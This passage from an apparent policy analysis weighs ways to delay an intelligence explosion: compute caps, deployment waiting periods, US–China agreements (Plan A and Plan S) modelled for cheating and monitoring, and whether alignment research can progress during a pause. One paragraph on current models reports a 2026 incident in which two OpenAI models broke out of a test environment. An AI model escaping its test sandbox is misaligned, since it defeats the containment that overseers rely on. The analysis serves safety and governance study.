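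Pachocki also listed difficulties, including that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and that nobody knows how low it can go. Larsen and colleagues are less worried about these. They think a third party could build a shared test set, and that the case for slowing down is already clear without knowing exactly which level of perplexity is dangerous. They worry more that companies would keep discovering better algorithms while the limit was in force, then use them all at once when it ended, so they would also restrict research on pretraining algorithms.

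### Moving compute away from capabilities research

Restricting compute affects the research more directly. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose capping the share of a company's compute that goes into making AI more capable. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year.

The company would move its chips to other work. In Larsen and Dean's example, which has a slightly looser cap, a company cuts capabilities work, including the customer traffic that it trains on, from 66% of its compute to 20%. Serving customers rises from 19% to 51%, and the shares for misuse safeguards and for research that does not advance capabilities each rise from 4% to 11%. This should cost a company less than leaving chips idle, because customers pay for much of the compute that it moves out of capabilities work.

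The proposal depends on companies accounting honestly for how they use their chips. Each company would log the chip type, hours and purpose of every job, and convert the hours to a common unit. People and AI classifiers would then sort the jobs. Larsen and Dean count a job as capabilities work if it makes AI more capable at all, even if it also improves safety, so that a company cannot pass off capabilities research as safety research. An independent auditor would check the result, which the company might publish every two weeks.

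A company could still hide work by running it on chips rented elsewhere or by misclassifying it. In the longer version on the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) argue that the basic method would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, but that further measures could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat. If that means 6% of total compute, a company with a 15% cap could be using about 21%. They published quickly because of the urgency and are not very confident in any particular detail.

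A different model gives some idea of whether a one-year delay is plausible. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which the speed of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Labour includes the work of both people and AI systems. If a company cut its research compute from 66% of its total compute to 15% and labour stayed the same, software progress would slow to about 51% of its former speed. A milestone one year away would then take almost two years to reach.

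This is only a rough check. AI researchers also run on compute, so the cap would probably reduce labour too, which would lengthen the delay. If labour fell in the same proportion, progress would drop to 23% of its former speed. But a company's total compute keeps growing, so 15% of it in 2028 could be much more than 15% in 2027, which would shorten the delay.

Whether caps or waiting periods work better depends partly on why AI research has sped up. METR, an organisation that measures what AI can do, guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. Tadepalli argues that the share is below 50%. Some of the acceleration comes from extra compute for experiments, which a company has a strong incentive to buy when AI makes its researchers more productive. If Tadepalli is right, a waiting period affects less of the acceleration than METR's figure suggests,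 and caps on research compute look better.

In the forum post *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026), Lifland and Dean judge compute caps to be about as good as waiting periods, or slightly better. A cap slows research immediately, while more of a waiting period's benefits come in the long term. They would ideally combine the two, but think the policies are close enough in value that supporters should push for one if it is much more feasible.

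### What one government could require

A government, unlike a company, can impose binding rules on every developer in the country. Lifland and colleagues think the US government could do this today with almost no preparation, though preparation would make the rules more effective and less costly.

The simplest rule is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including models that a company uses only internally. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their compute to serve customers. If nobody abroad takes the lead, the delay is at most roughly as long as the pause.

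A longer-lasting rule would set minimum shares of compute, for example 70% for customers and 25% for safety research. That leaves at most 5% for everything else, a third of what Larsen and Dean's cap allows. Lifland and colleagues would require companies to publish nearly all the code and results from that 25%, rather than ask auditors to decide what counts as safety research. A company would have little reason to secretly use that compute for capabilities research, because its rivals could read the results. The government would also measure the models' capabilities and adjust the shares if progress was still too fast.

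Lifland and colleagues regard a limit on risk itself as the ideal rule, if independent assessors can apply it well. They give the example of allowing a company less than a 1% risk of existential catastrophe per month. A company just under that limit for a whole year would still run a total risk of about 11%, so a real limit would presumably have to be stricter. In principle, such a rule suits slow research better than a fixed wait, because it could hold up development until someone shows that the next model is safe enough, even if that takes many years.

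Amodei favours blocking models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety and security. Assessors would then have to estimate a risk that nobody knows how to measure well, under pressure from companies with a great deal to gain. Lifland thinks the government should have the power to block dangerous models, but for now he prefers caps on research compute. Compliance with a cap would be easier to audit than an argument for safety, because auditors can count hours on chips.

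One country's rules do not bind developers abroad. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the US can tolerate a slowdown because its main advantage over China is having about nine times as much AI compute, rather than a few months' lead in research. Even so, national rules can delay dangerous AI only for as long as a foreign rival would need to catch up and build it.

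### Slower growth in compute

Growth in the supply of compute can also slow because companies run short of money or governments restrict chips and data centres. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, calculated how this would affect the time horizon of AI agents. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs to do the software tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts.

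Let Y be the time horizon, C the compute used for training, E the compute used for experiments, and A the efficiency of the algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues assume that

Y = F(A · C)

and

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ, with λ and β positive.

In the first equation, better algorithms have the same effect as more training compute. In the second, more experiments improve algorithms faster, and the exponent 1 − β allows for ideas becoming harder to find as algorithms improve. If E grows at a constant rate, the growth rate of A soon settles at λ/β times that rate.

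If both kinds of compute grow at the same rate g, then A · C grows at (1 + λ/β) · g. Between 2019 and 2025, the time horizon Y and compute both grew at roughly constant rates, which implies that Y is proportional to some power γ of A · C. The time horizon therefore grows at γ · (1 + λ/β) · g. Only g depends on how fast companies add compute, so halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. The time horizon would then double every 14 months instead of every 7, as it did in those years, and a milestone three doublings away would take 42 months instead of 21.

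To test the assumption about γ, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family used essentially the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. On a logarithmic scale, a single slope explained about 91% of the remaining variation in time horizon, and about 95% after the researchers adjusted for how efficiently each model used its compute. They do not consider this decisive, because the test covered only two families and the line flattens somewhat at the top.

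Under OpenAI's own projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028, the model predicts that AI will complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033 instead of 2029. An 80% success rate comes seven years later than the old trend suggests, because more of the progress it needs falls in the slow period. Progress has sped up since 2025, so these dates now look too late, and the relationship between the two growth rates is more useful than the dates.

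The assumptions of Whitfill and colleagues also allow a second check on the 15% cap. In OpenAI's data, compute doubled roughly every 7 months, about as fast as the time horizon. A cut from 66% to 15% undoes a little over two doublings, or about 15 months of growth. Under these assumptions, the cap would eventually delay each later milestone by about that long. This is close to Larsen and Dean's estimate of a year, although it comes from a different model and older growth rates.

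The result holds only while compute, rather than researchers' labour, limits software progress. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and add human labour to the equation for algorithms in an appendix. If labour keeps growing while compute slows, growth in the time horizon slows by less than half. If AI supplies the labour, better algorithms also provide more and better researchers, who then improve the algorithms further. This loop could in principle keep accelerating even without new chips, a scenario researchers call a software-only singularity. Slower growth in compute might then give alignment research little extra time. METR's estimate suggests that AI labour already matters a good deal, while Tadepalli's argument suggests that compute still matters too.

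### How the estimates compare

| Instrument | Estimated delay | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week postponement of pretraining | 2 to 3 days (Lifland) | The company's other research continues |
| 14-day wait before a new model does AI research | 2 weeks to a superhuman AI researcher and 4 weeks to near-full automation of white-collar work (Lifland); 37 days to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | The rule applies throughout the period of rapid progress |
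| 60-day wait | 126 days to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | Research continues with a slightly older model |
| 60- to 90-day wait | 2 months to a superhuman AI researcher and 3.5 to 5 months to near-full automation of white-collar work (Lifland) | The rule starts in January 2027 and covers every improvement |
| Limit on perplexity | Depends on the level of the limit and how long it lasts | Later training cannot make up for weaker pretraining |
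| 15% cap on compute for capabilities research | About 1 year (Larsen and Dean) | The cap starts in January 2027 and auditors can enforce it |
| Half the growth in compute | Doubles the time to later milestones (Whitfill and colleagues) | Software progress does not feed on itself |

Most of these numbers trace back to the AI Futures Project. Lifland, Larsen and Dean all work on its proposals, and Gould and Bostock used its model. Gould and Bostock's figure of 126 days for a 60-day wait falls within Lifland's range of 3.5 to 5 months, but this agreement is weak evidence that either is right. If the model's estimate of how much each new AI system speeds up research is too high, so is its estimate of the benefit of every waiting period. The rough checks on the compute cap are more independent, but they rely on simple formulas.

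The group's forecasts have also changed quickly. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, used to give a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the whole group thought one would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed progress substantially. A cap that starts in January 2027 can delay the explosion by a year only if it hasn't begun by then. If governments don't pass the law until 2028, the estimate no longer applies.

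Most of these delays fall short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped for in September. Anthropic's two measures would together add about 40 days, even if every rival copied the waiting period. A 60-day wait would add about four months. Gould and Bostock conclude that the current proposals would not provide the extra year or two, though Amodei's plan leaves room for an agency to lengthen the wait and for companies to agree on stricter limits. Of the measures with a published estimate, only the cap on research compute reaches a year. Combining the cap with a waiting period would probably lengthen the delay, but by less than the waiting period would add on its own if the cap left each new model with less research to speed up.

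Larsen and Dean think that even a year would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and they want people to use that year to set up a more durable policy. A year would not be enough for the slow agenda in the earlier example either, unless something else also saved time.

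## How long could an international agreement hold?

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the US paused AI development alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the US and China paused together but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, they expect the next closest developer to catch up within a couple of years. A delay of many years therefore requires the US and China to agree, and eventually nearly all other countries to join them.

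### How long a leader stays ahead after it stops

A rival's catch-up time, the time it would need to reach the leader's capability if the leader stopped, can be longer than its present lag. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a rival that advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it helps the rival less as the gap narrows.

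Let G be the gap when the leader stops, δ the share of it that diffusion closes each month, and a the speed of the rival's own research. If a is constant, the catch-up time is

T = (1/δ) · ln(1 + δG/a).

Suppose the rival is six months behind and 80% of its progress comes from diffusion. It closes the first half of the gap in a little under four months and the second half in more than eight, so it catches up after about 12 months. At its initial speed, it would have taken six.

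Gan assumed the 12-month catch-up time, taking it from the AI Futures Project, which implies that diffusion accounts for 81% of the rival's initial progress in the full model. The model therefore shows how a catch-up time could be twice the lag, but it isn't evidence that China's is. A rival that kept pace entirely through its own research would catch up in about six months, as Scher and colleagues expect.

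The leader can lengthen this period a little. In Gan's simulations, slowing the rival's own research by a quarter, for instance by restricting its access to chips, adds about one and a half months, and halving diffusion through better security adds about three months.

### Plan A and Plan S

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a scenario it recommends rather than predicts. In it, the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence by ten years, from 2030 to 2040. They reach an agreement in 2029, let AI improve under supervision until it matches top human experts in 2035, pause there, and restart in 2040. In the earlier example, a delay that long gave the slow agenda a 90% chance of finishing in time.

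This agreement, called Plan A, depends on control of chips. According to *Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post by a contributor to the scenario, the two countries would jointly control the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones, and move nearly all of them to data centres that both sides can audit. Only a few companies design or make advanced chips, and all are in the US, China or countries under their influence. Most existing chips sit in data centres too big to hide, and inspectors could trace many of the others through sales records. The planners estimate that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips.

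Inspectors could ignore phones and home computers. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10% of all the phones and home computers in the world, and nobody could link that many together in secret. AI companies would keep training models, but below a capability limit that both countries raise at the same time. The companies would also publish their training code and algorithms but keep the models' weights secret.

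Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a stricter agreement, often called Plan S. It would halt progress towards superintelligence until people can develop it safely, which could take decades. It would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 FLOP (arithmetic operations). Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the ban would cover models well behind today's frontier. People could still use existing models.

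A limit on compute does not stop progress by itself, because better algorithms get more out of the same chips. Plan S would therefore also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Governments would enforce the research ban partly through interviews and whistleblowers. They would track chips from the factory onwards, gather existing ones into monitored facilities, and impose sanctions on countries that refused to take part. As a last resort, they would disrupt a dangerous project.

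Both plans are difficult for governments to carry out, since Plan S requires them to police ideas and Plan A requires them to decide, technique by technique, which improvements are safe enough to use. In an online debate about the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, one commenter guessed that regulators could slow algorithmic progress by at most a factor of two in this way, but trusted governments to control chips and factories, which are physical objects.

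Some of the inspection could begin at once. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes inspectors who visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. But counting chips does not reveal what they are computing, and Astral Codex Ten expects the technology for monitoring that to take another one to two years.

### Why an agreement weakens with time

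If both countries stop improving their AI, the gap between them stays the same, but their compute keeps growing. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that four times the compute makes research twice as fast, so research capacity doubles every year. A rival that starts cheating on the first day of the pause needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen capability. If it starts after one year, it needs only 8.6 months, and if it starts after two years, it needs 5.7.

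The leader has to discover the cheating and restart its own programme within that window, so a shorter window requires more monitoring. Let w be the window in months and m the monthly rate at which monitoring would detect a secret programme. The chance that inspectors detect it within the window is 1 − e^(−mw).

Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it cheats successfully, 1.0 if both race, and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. A country that inspectors catch in time gets 1.0, because the other side restarts. Cheating does not pay on average if

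3.2 · e^(−mw) + 1.0 · (1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5,

which means that m must be at least 0.383/w. Halving the window therefore doubles the monitoring that the countries need.

Monitoring at a rate of m findings per month also lowers each country's payoff by 27m. Cooperating instead of racing raises that payoff by only 1.5, so neither country will accept more than 1.5/27, or about 0.056, findings per month. That rate deters cheating only while the window is at least 6.9 months long. In Gan's main example, the window shrinks to that length after 18.9 months. From then on, enough monitoring to deter cheating would lower each country's payoff by more than the agreement raises it.

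An agreement can also require both countries to do the same amount of safety research, and have inspectors verify it. In Gan's simulation of a 36-month pause, this requirement lowers the chance of a catastrophe by about a third. That makes cooperation worth more and cheating less tempting, and the agreement lasts until month 25.5. The results for this and other cases are below.

| Case | Last month in which both countries would cooperate |
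|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Verified matched safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring at half the cost | 31.8 |
| Monitoring at twice the cost | Never |
| Two months needed to restart after a finding | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Rival six months behind, with equal compute and no diffusion | Never |
| Equal capability and compute, with a 12-month lead decisive | 12.4 |

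With monitoring at half the cost, the agreement does not fail at month 31.8, because the proposed pause ends at month 36. A country that began cheating that late would not have time to overtake before the other country restarted development.

These dates are illustrative and shouldn't be read as forecasts, because Gan chose the payoffs without evidence of how governments value survival or control, and different choices change the dates a great deal. In one variation, Gan uses the risks from the model's own simulations, in which a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. The leader would rather keep waiting than resume such a dangerous race, so its threat to restart doesn't deter anyone. Safety research makes the threat believable after 6.1 months, and cooperation lasts from then until month 10.4. If a race has only a 28% chance of catastrophe, the agreement is worth less to both sides,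 and its drawbacks outweigh its benefits almost immediately.

The minimum monitoring needed to deter cheating would have only a 32% chance of catching a secret programme in time. That chance is high enough that cheating isn't worth the risk, but a government that tried it anyway would probably not be caught in time. It is less clear what that government would gain. Gan treats the leader as having lost once the rival passes the leader's frozen capability. But in the simulation, a leader that waits out all 36 months still reaches the final milestone first, because its research is so much faster. If only finishing first matters, the rival has much less reason to cheat than the main example implies.

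### Could Plan A's pause last five years?

Plan A's pause lasts 60 months, almost twice the longest period in the table. But Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, or quadruples each year, and it would grow more slowly than that during Plan A's pause. According to Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, the world's compute would grow about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033 under the plan, and then by only 26 to 100% a year from 2034 to 2040.

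Gan's formula for two equal rivals gives a rough idea of the difference. The last month in which they would cooperate is

d = (1/γ) · ln[(e^(12γ) − 1)/(e^(6.89γ) − 1)],

where γ is the monthly growth rate of research capacity, 12 months is the lead that would be decisive, and 6.89 months is the shortest window that the countries can afford to monitor. With Gan's growth rate, this gives 12.4 months. With the middle of Plan A's range, about 58% a year, it gives about 32 months, and with the slowest growth about 60. If the number of chips stopped growing altogether, the window would not shrink at all as long as both countries' AI stayed frozen.

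Capping chips only from 2035 would be too late, though, since most of the growth in compute comes before then. On the figures Forethought cites, compute would be about a thousand times greater in 2035 than in 2030, and another ten times greater by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 could therefore take about three days in 2035 and less than a day in 2040. A country that discovered a secret programme would have far less than 12 months to respond.

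This is a severe form of compute overhang, the computing power that accumulates during a pause and speeds up progress afterwards. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by a member of the Plan A team, explains why the plan accepts it. Algorithms leak easily to secret projects, whereas governments can guard chips. Plentiful compute also lets companies use safer but less efficient methods.

Plan A would put new American data centres in Mongolia and new Chinese ones in Canada, so that neither country could defend its data centres from the other if the agreement collapsed. Each would then destroy its own rather than lose them. The planners call this mutually assured compute destruction. Forethought doubts that governments would go through with it. They would have to act within days or even hours, and to prevent rapid rebuilding they would also have to destroy chip factories and much of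 an economy that by then depended on AI and robots.

Forethought leans towards the opposite policy, which stops the construction of data centres and chip factories and lets software improve slowly. If this policy proved wrong, countries could build more chips later, but they would be very reluctant to destroy chips they already had. The drawbacks are that software leaks and gains from better software may be harder to make safe than gains from larger models whose reasoning people can read.

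Limits on chips could also outlast the agreement. One commenter in the *AI 2040* debate thought heavy restrictions on supply might gain 15 to 30 years. Another proposed dismantling the chip factories and the machines that equip them, and estimated that even after the agreement broke down, countries would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild them and train frontier models again. One of the scenario's authors called this plausibly as good as Plan A or better, but warned that a secret project with 100,000 chips would have a far greater advantage in a world where nobody else had many. A delay that continues after an agreement collapses is especially valuable for slow alignment research, because nobody can promise that the agreement will last.

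### How agreements end

Astral Codex Ten compares Plan A with arms control. The START treaties between the US and Russia lasted a few decades, until Russia's war in Ukraine undermined the last of them, while the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. One member of the Plan A team puts the chance that an international slowdown breaks down or seriously degrades within ten years at about 50%. If the annual risk is constant, it is about 7%, and the agreement has a slightly more than even chance of failing during the 11 years Plan A needs it to last, from 2029 to 2040. Another member puts the risk that a secret project overtakes the agreement, or forces the other countries to abandon it, at about 20%.

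Countries can also leave openly. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined arms control and environmental treaties and found that they mostly cover withdrawal by a single country. None of them set out the conditions for ending the treaty as a whole. For AI, Finke recommends a fixed term, during which a new organisation would work out when development could safely resume. A country could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest frontier data centre took to build. Alignment researchers could then be sure of only four more months at any given time, even if they expected many years.

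Another weakness of a fixed term is that developers can prepare to speed up on the day it ends. Finke also considers ending the limits only when experts agree that alignment methods work. This would suit slow research best, since the agreement would last as long as the research did. But governments may disagree with the experts about the danger, and they would be less willing to sign an agreement that let a council decide when they could resume development.

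### The case against a pause

Amodei opposes a full pause partly because he worries that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. He also expects great benefits from AI and believes that people can build it safely, and he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He wants the US to seek cooperation with China on safety while keeping its export controls on chips.

Lifland replies that the US lead is far shorter than the many years of slowdown he thinks safety requires, so only an agreement can provide that time. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the US is serious, and then negotiate Plan A or Plan S. If China insisted on racing no matter what the US offered, he would resume development as slowly as possible without falling behind, so he too is unwilling to let China win.

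On whether a pause is feasible, Gan points out that the US and the Soviet Union limited nuclear weapons despite their rivalry, and that nearly every country joined the agreement to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. These precedents show that rivals can accept limits and inspections, but neither treaty required countries to give up a technology they expected to bring enormous economic growth. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not exist yet.

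Some also worry that restraint would hand the lead to less careful developers. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology executives made this case in Washington. Alex Karp of Palantir argued that either the US or its adversaries would own AI, and Alexandr Wang of Scale AI warned a congressional subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on it. Both companies won large defence contracts in the same period. Their commercial interest in the argument is a reason to check it rather than dismiss it.

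Gan's simulations partly support the worry. In them, if the rival keeps racing, capping the monthly risk that the leader's companies may take raises the chance of a global catastrophe from 80% to 97%. The cap slows the leader most when AI is very capable, which gives the rival time to catch up and become a second source of danger.

But this is an argument only against some kinds of restraint by one country. In the same simulations, a 12-month pause by the leader alone, spent on safety research, lowers the chance of catastrophe to 29%. A 12-month pause by both countries lowers it only slightly further, to 27%, but they can extend the pause without either falling behind, and a 24-month joint pause lowers it to 7%. These results all assume that the first country to finish can make the other's AI harmless. If it can't, the chance of catastrophe after a 24-month joint pause is 79%.

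The US could also lose its lead through the terms of the agreement itself. Forethought notes that under Plan A, China would go from far behind to more than half as much compute as the US by 2040, and would be able to read the algorithms that American companies publish. If the agreement then failed, China would be much better placed to win the race. To prevent this, Plan A would keep reserves of chips in the old proportions. If the agreement failed, each country would destroy its other chips and fall back on its reserve, which works only if both countries actually destroy them. Forethought still thinks that Plan A reduces the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it increases the risk of Chinese domination.

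This trade-off may be unavoidable. Astral Codex Ten predicts that China would welcome an enforced tie because China is losing the race. In Gan's model, a rival that expects to do badly in a race gains more from cheating, and cooperation ends in month 10.8 if the leader would win 55% of control instead of half. But bringing the rival closer in compute shortens the time each country has to respond to cheating. The terms most likely to persuade China to sign could therefore make the agreement harder to maintain.

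### Contacts between the US and China

Official contacts are still far from either plan. In November 2024 the two governments reached an agreement on the use of AI in nuclear command and control, and *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) suggests building on it with an official dialogue about military AI. In September 2026, during a Chinese state visit to the US, the White House took steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline could help each government tell an accident from an attack, but it would not give them a way to count chips or limit training.

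Plan A leaves three years for negotiations. But the AI Futures Project's November forecast is that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, two years before the agreement in Plan A. Governments that wanted a pause before then would probably have to start with inspectors and cameras while engineers finished the technology for checking what the chips are doing.

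## Can alignment research advance while AI capabilities stand still?

A years-long pause helps alignment research only if researchers can make progress while the models stay the same. Nora Belrose, who led interpretability research at EleutherAI, argued in a 2023 online debate about pausing AI that they mostly can't. Many of the replies below come from the same debate.

### Belrose's argument

Belrose argues that alignment research depends on feedback. People almost never get a complex system right at the first attempt, so researchers have to see how a model behaves, correct it and look again. A pause in 2023 would have limited them to models no stronger than GPT-4. Belrose thought developers could already align GPT-4 quite well, so researchers had little left to learn from it. Users could still trick it into writing harmful text, but Belrose regarded this as a lack of robustness rather than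 alignment, since people can manipulate even a well-meaning person.

Belrose also argued that advances in alignment and capability are almost inseparable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people rate a model's answers and training steers the model towards the ones they prefer. This method made language models better behaved, but also much more useful. If most alignment methods also improve capabilities, a government can't halt progress in capabilities without halting much of the progress in alignment too.

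Belrose also points to the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to experiment on. They worked on theory, argued about philosophy and ran some toy experiments. Belrose calls this period the last "pause" and thinks researchers achieved very little in it and may have done harm by spreading misleading ideas. In a new pause, false but plausible speculation could again become orthodoxy because no experiment would refute it. Belrose later clarified that the quality of research would fall considerably, but that the field would not return completely to pure theory.

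### Do current models have anything left to teach?

If alignment requires only good behaviour in tests, Belrose had a reasonable case that researchers had little left to learn from GPT-4. Critics replied that a model might only have learned to play a pleasant character, and that its behaviour in training does not show which goals it would pursue elsewhere.

Belrose answered that neural networks are "white boxes", because developers can read every number in them and calculate how to change each one to improve the model's behaviour. One critic compared this to having a terabyte of compiled software with no documentation, where an engineer can look at all of it and still not know what it does. Another pointed out that researchers needed weeks or months to understand tiny parts of models two generations old.

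If alignment requires that kind of understanding, researchers have a lot left to study in existing models. One commenter estimated that GPT-4 alone could provide enough material for hundreds of doctoral theses, or five years of experiments. Matuschak observes in *Slow down AI* that much of the progress in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the computations inside a network, came from studying very small systems. Researchers can study small or old models without a pause, but a pause gives them more time to finish before much stronger models arrive.

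The results may not carry over to those stronger models. One commenter gave the example of a method with a 25% chance of failing at each new generation of models. If the failures are independent and nobody repairs the method, it has a 32% chance of still working after four generations. A pause delays the next generation, but researchers can't learn during the pause whether the method will work on it.

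Some faults also appear only once a model is capable of them. A supporter of Belrose's position claimed that no safety theorist had predicted hallucinations, or confidently stated falsehoods. A more serious case is the 2026 Hugging Face incident, in which two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment. Researchers could hardly have studied such a breakout in GPT-4, which mostly answered questions and could do little on its own. But the incident also weakens Belrose's argument against a pause now, because the best current models clearly still have alignment problems for researchers to fix.

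### Would a pause stop alignment research too?

How far a pause would restrict alignment research depends on what it covers. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute called for a pause only on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Under that pause, researchers could have continued to improve GPT-4's behaviour, even if this also made it more useful. *We're Not Ready*, an essay on pausing and regulating AI, describes a much broader pause, which would also cover new algorithms that could contribute significantly to stronger AI.

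Under a broad pause, someone has to decide which alignment methods also advance capabilities. Belrose feared that safety researchers would need government approval for their work, and that this would slow them down as drug regulation slows medical research. This is a problem for slow agendas, because a pause that lasts many years probably has to restrict algorithms as well as compute. Even a theory of agency might be restricted if regulators thought it could help people build more capable agents.

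One commenter replied that alignment would not fall further behind during a pause, since capabilities would stand still too. That is true, and governments could use the time to prepare better rules. But if alignment research also stood still, slow agendas would be no closer to completion when the pause ended.

### What do the years before large language models show?

Alignment researchers before 2020 lacked capable models, but they were also very few in number and didn't know what kind of AI they were preparing for. One participant in the debate agreed that the early work was much less useful than current work, but mainly blamed the uncertainty about what kind of AI to expect. Most researchers now expect powerful AI to come from deep learning, the training of large neural networks, so a theorist working during a pause would at least know what a theory has to describe.

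All of these changes happened within a few years, so no one can tell from the record how much each one mattered. A researcher closer to Belrose's view valued one year of current progress above ten years of the work done before 2018. Even if that is right, part of the difference is that more people now do the work. The years before 2018 were also not really a pause, because AI capabilities kept advancing.

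Some of the evidence of failure is also disputed. Belrose called "assistance games", a research programme that the computer scientist Stuart Russell started in 2016, mostly irrelevant to modern AI, and cited a review by a former student of Russell's. The former student objected to this use of the review. Assistance games describe how an AI system should behave, as an assistant rather than an independent agent, while deep learning is a way of getting it to behave like that. Researchers had already combined the two. The theory was roughly right, since today's chatbots do behave much like such assistants, but the former student doubted that the research had much influence on them.

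The early record shows that theorists can work for years without an agreed way to tell whether they are making progress, but it doesn't show that theory fails without models. A pause today would isolate theorists less, since they could test at least some of their ideas on current models.

### Which agendas need new models?

Belrose's objection is strongest for work that needs a more capable model than anyone has, such as finding out whether people can reliably supervise an AI that is better than they are at almost everything. Researchers can imitate this situation by giving a current model a weaker supervisor, but they can't be sure the results apply to the stronger model until it exists.

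Researchers can work out what the parts of an existing model compute with only that model, enough people and enough computing power. A pause could even help, because the model would stay at the frontier while they studied it instead of becoming obsolete within months.

Researchers can develop a mathematical theory of agency during a pause, just as they could have before deep learning, because the work requires no AI model. The plan to raise human intelligence doesn't require a new AI model either, though AI might speed it up.

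For some projects, it is harder to tell whether progress depends on more capable AI. One participant in the debate said that Paul Christiano's research on eliciting latent knowledge, or getting an AI to report what it knows, could have been done in 2017. An interpretability researcher replied that much of the later work on this problem had reinvented existing methods. The researcher preferred to study it through experiments, such as trying to extract new scientific knowledge from AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures.

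Researchers can develop a general theory of neural networks on current models, but the most important test of its predictions requires a new model. They could reduce this need by fitting the theory to older models and testing its predictions on the best current ones.

Many slow agendas lose little from a pause because they need serial time more than access to stronger models. Belrose's warning about false theories still applies, but researchers would face the same risk without a pause and have less time to discover a mistake.

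### What has changed since GPT-4?

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, thinks a pause shortly after the release of GPT-4 would have produced almost nothing useful. Amodei has a similar view, that a pause made little sense in 2023. Developments since then support both views for experiments on dangerous behaviour, because researchers can now study AI agents that carry out long tasks, work in swarms and break into other computers.

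Alignment research as a whole would have gained more than "almost nothing" from a six-month pause. Interpretability researchers already had more to study in GPT-4 than they could finish in that time, and work on a theory of agency would also have benefited, though six months would not have been enough to complete either.

Current models can also help with research that doesn't study them. If AI development had paused at GPT-4, theorists would have had a weak assistant. The best current models can solve some open problems in mathematics, so a pause today could be more useful even to a purely mathematical agenda.

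It is less certain that AI helps as much with conceptual work. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, an online exchange about improving the long-term future, one participant proposed using an immediate pause to work on metaphilosophy, the study of how philosophical reasoning works and what makes it good, so that later AI systems would be competent advisers on moral and philosophical questions. Davidson doubted that current AI could match people at philosophy and strategy, and expected a pause to achieve much more once AI could help with them. He thought AI might eventually speed up philosophy more than experimental science, because philosophy needs only thinking.

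The participant replied that AI might be unusually bad at philosophy and long-term strategy, since training works best where feedback is quick and easy to get. An AI that is good at persuasion but bad at philosophy could slow the field down by convincing people of bad ideas. Work on a theory of agency has the same problem where its claims are too imprecise to prove. For this kind of work, waiting for a more capable assistant could make things worse unless developers first learn to train it to reason well.

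### A pause or an equally long slowdown?

Davidson tentatively prefers a slowdown to a pause that causes the same total delay. In a slowdown, new problems keep appearing, but slowly enough that researchers can correct each one before the next arrives. A pause gives researchers a long time with one generation of models, but development then resumes at its old pace.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) presents a model that can be used to compare the two. In the model, AI developed at full speed takes 18 months to go from automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts. A company uses half of its compute for capabilities research, and its total compute doubles every six months.

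By Gan's formulas, a company that pauses for the first 12 months reaches the final milestone only about five months later than it would have without the pause, because it restarts with four times as much compute. It could finish on that same later date without pausing by cutting capabilities research to about 21% of its compute throughout. The pause spends 12 months at the starting level of capabilities, while the cut spreads the time over the whole range.

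| Policy | Time in the less capable half | Time in the more capable half |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 15.1 months | 2.9 months |
| 12-month pause at the start | 21.1 months, including the pause | 2.1 months |
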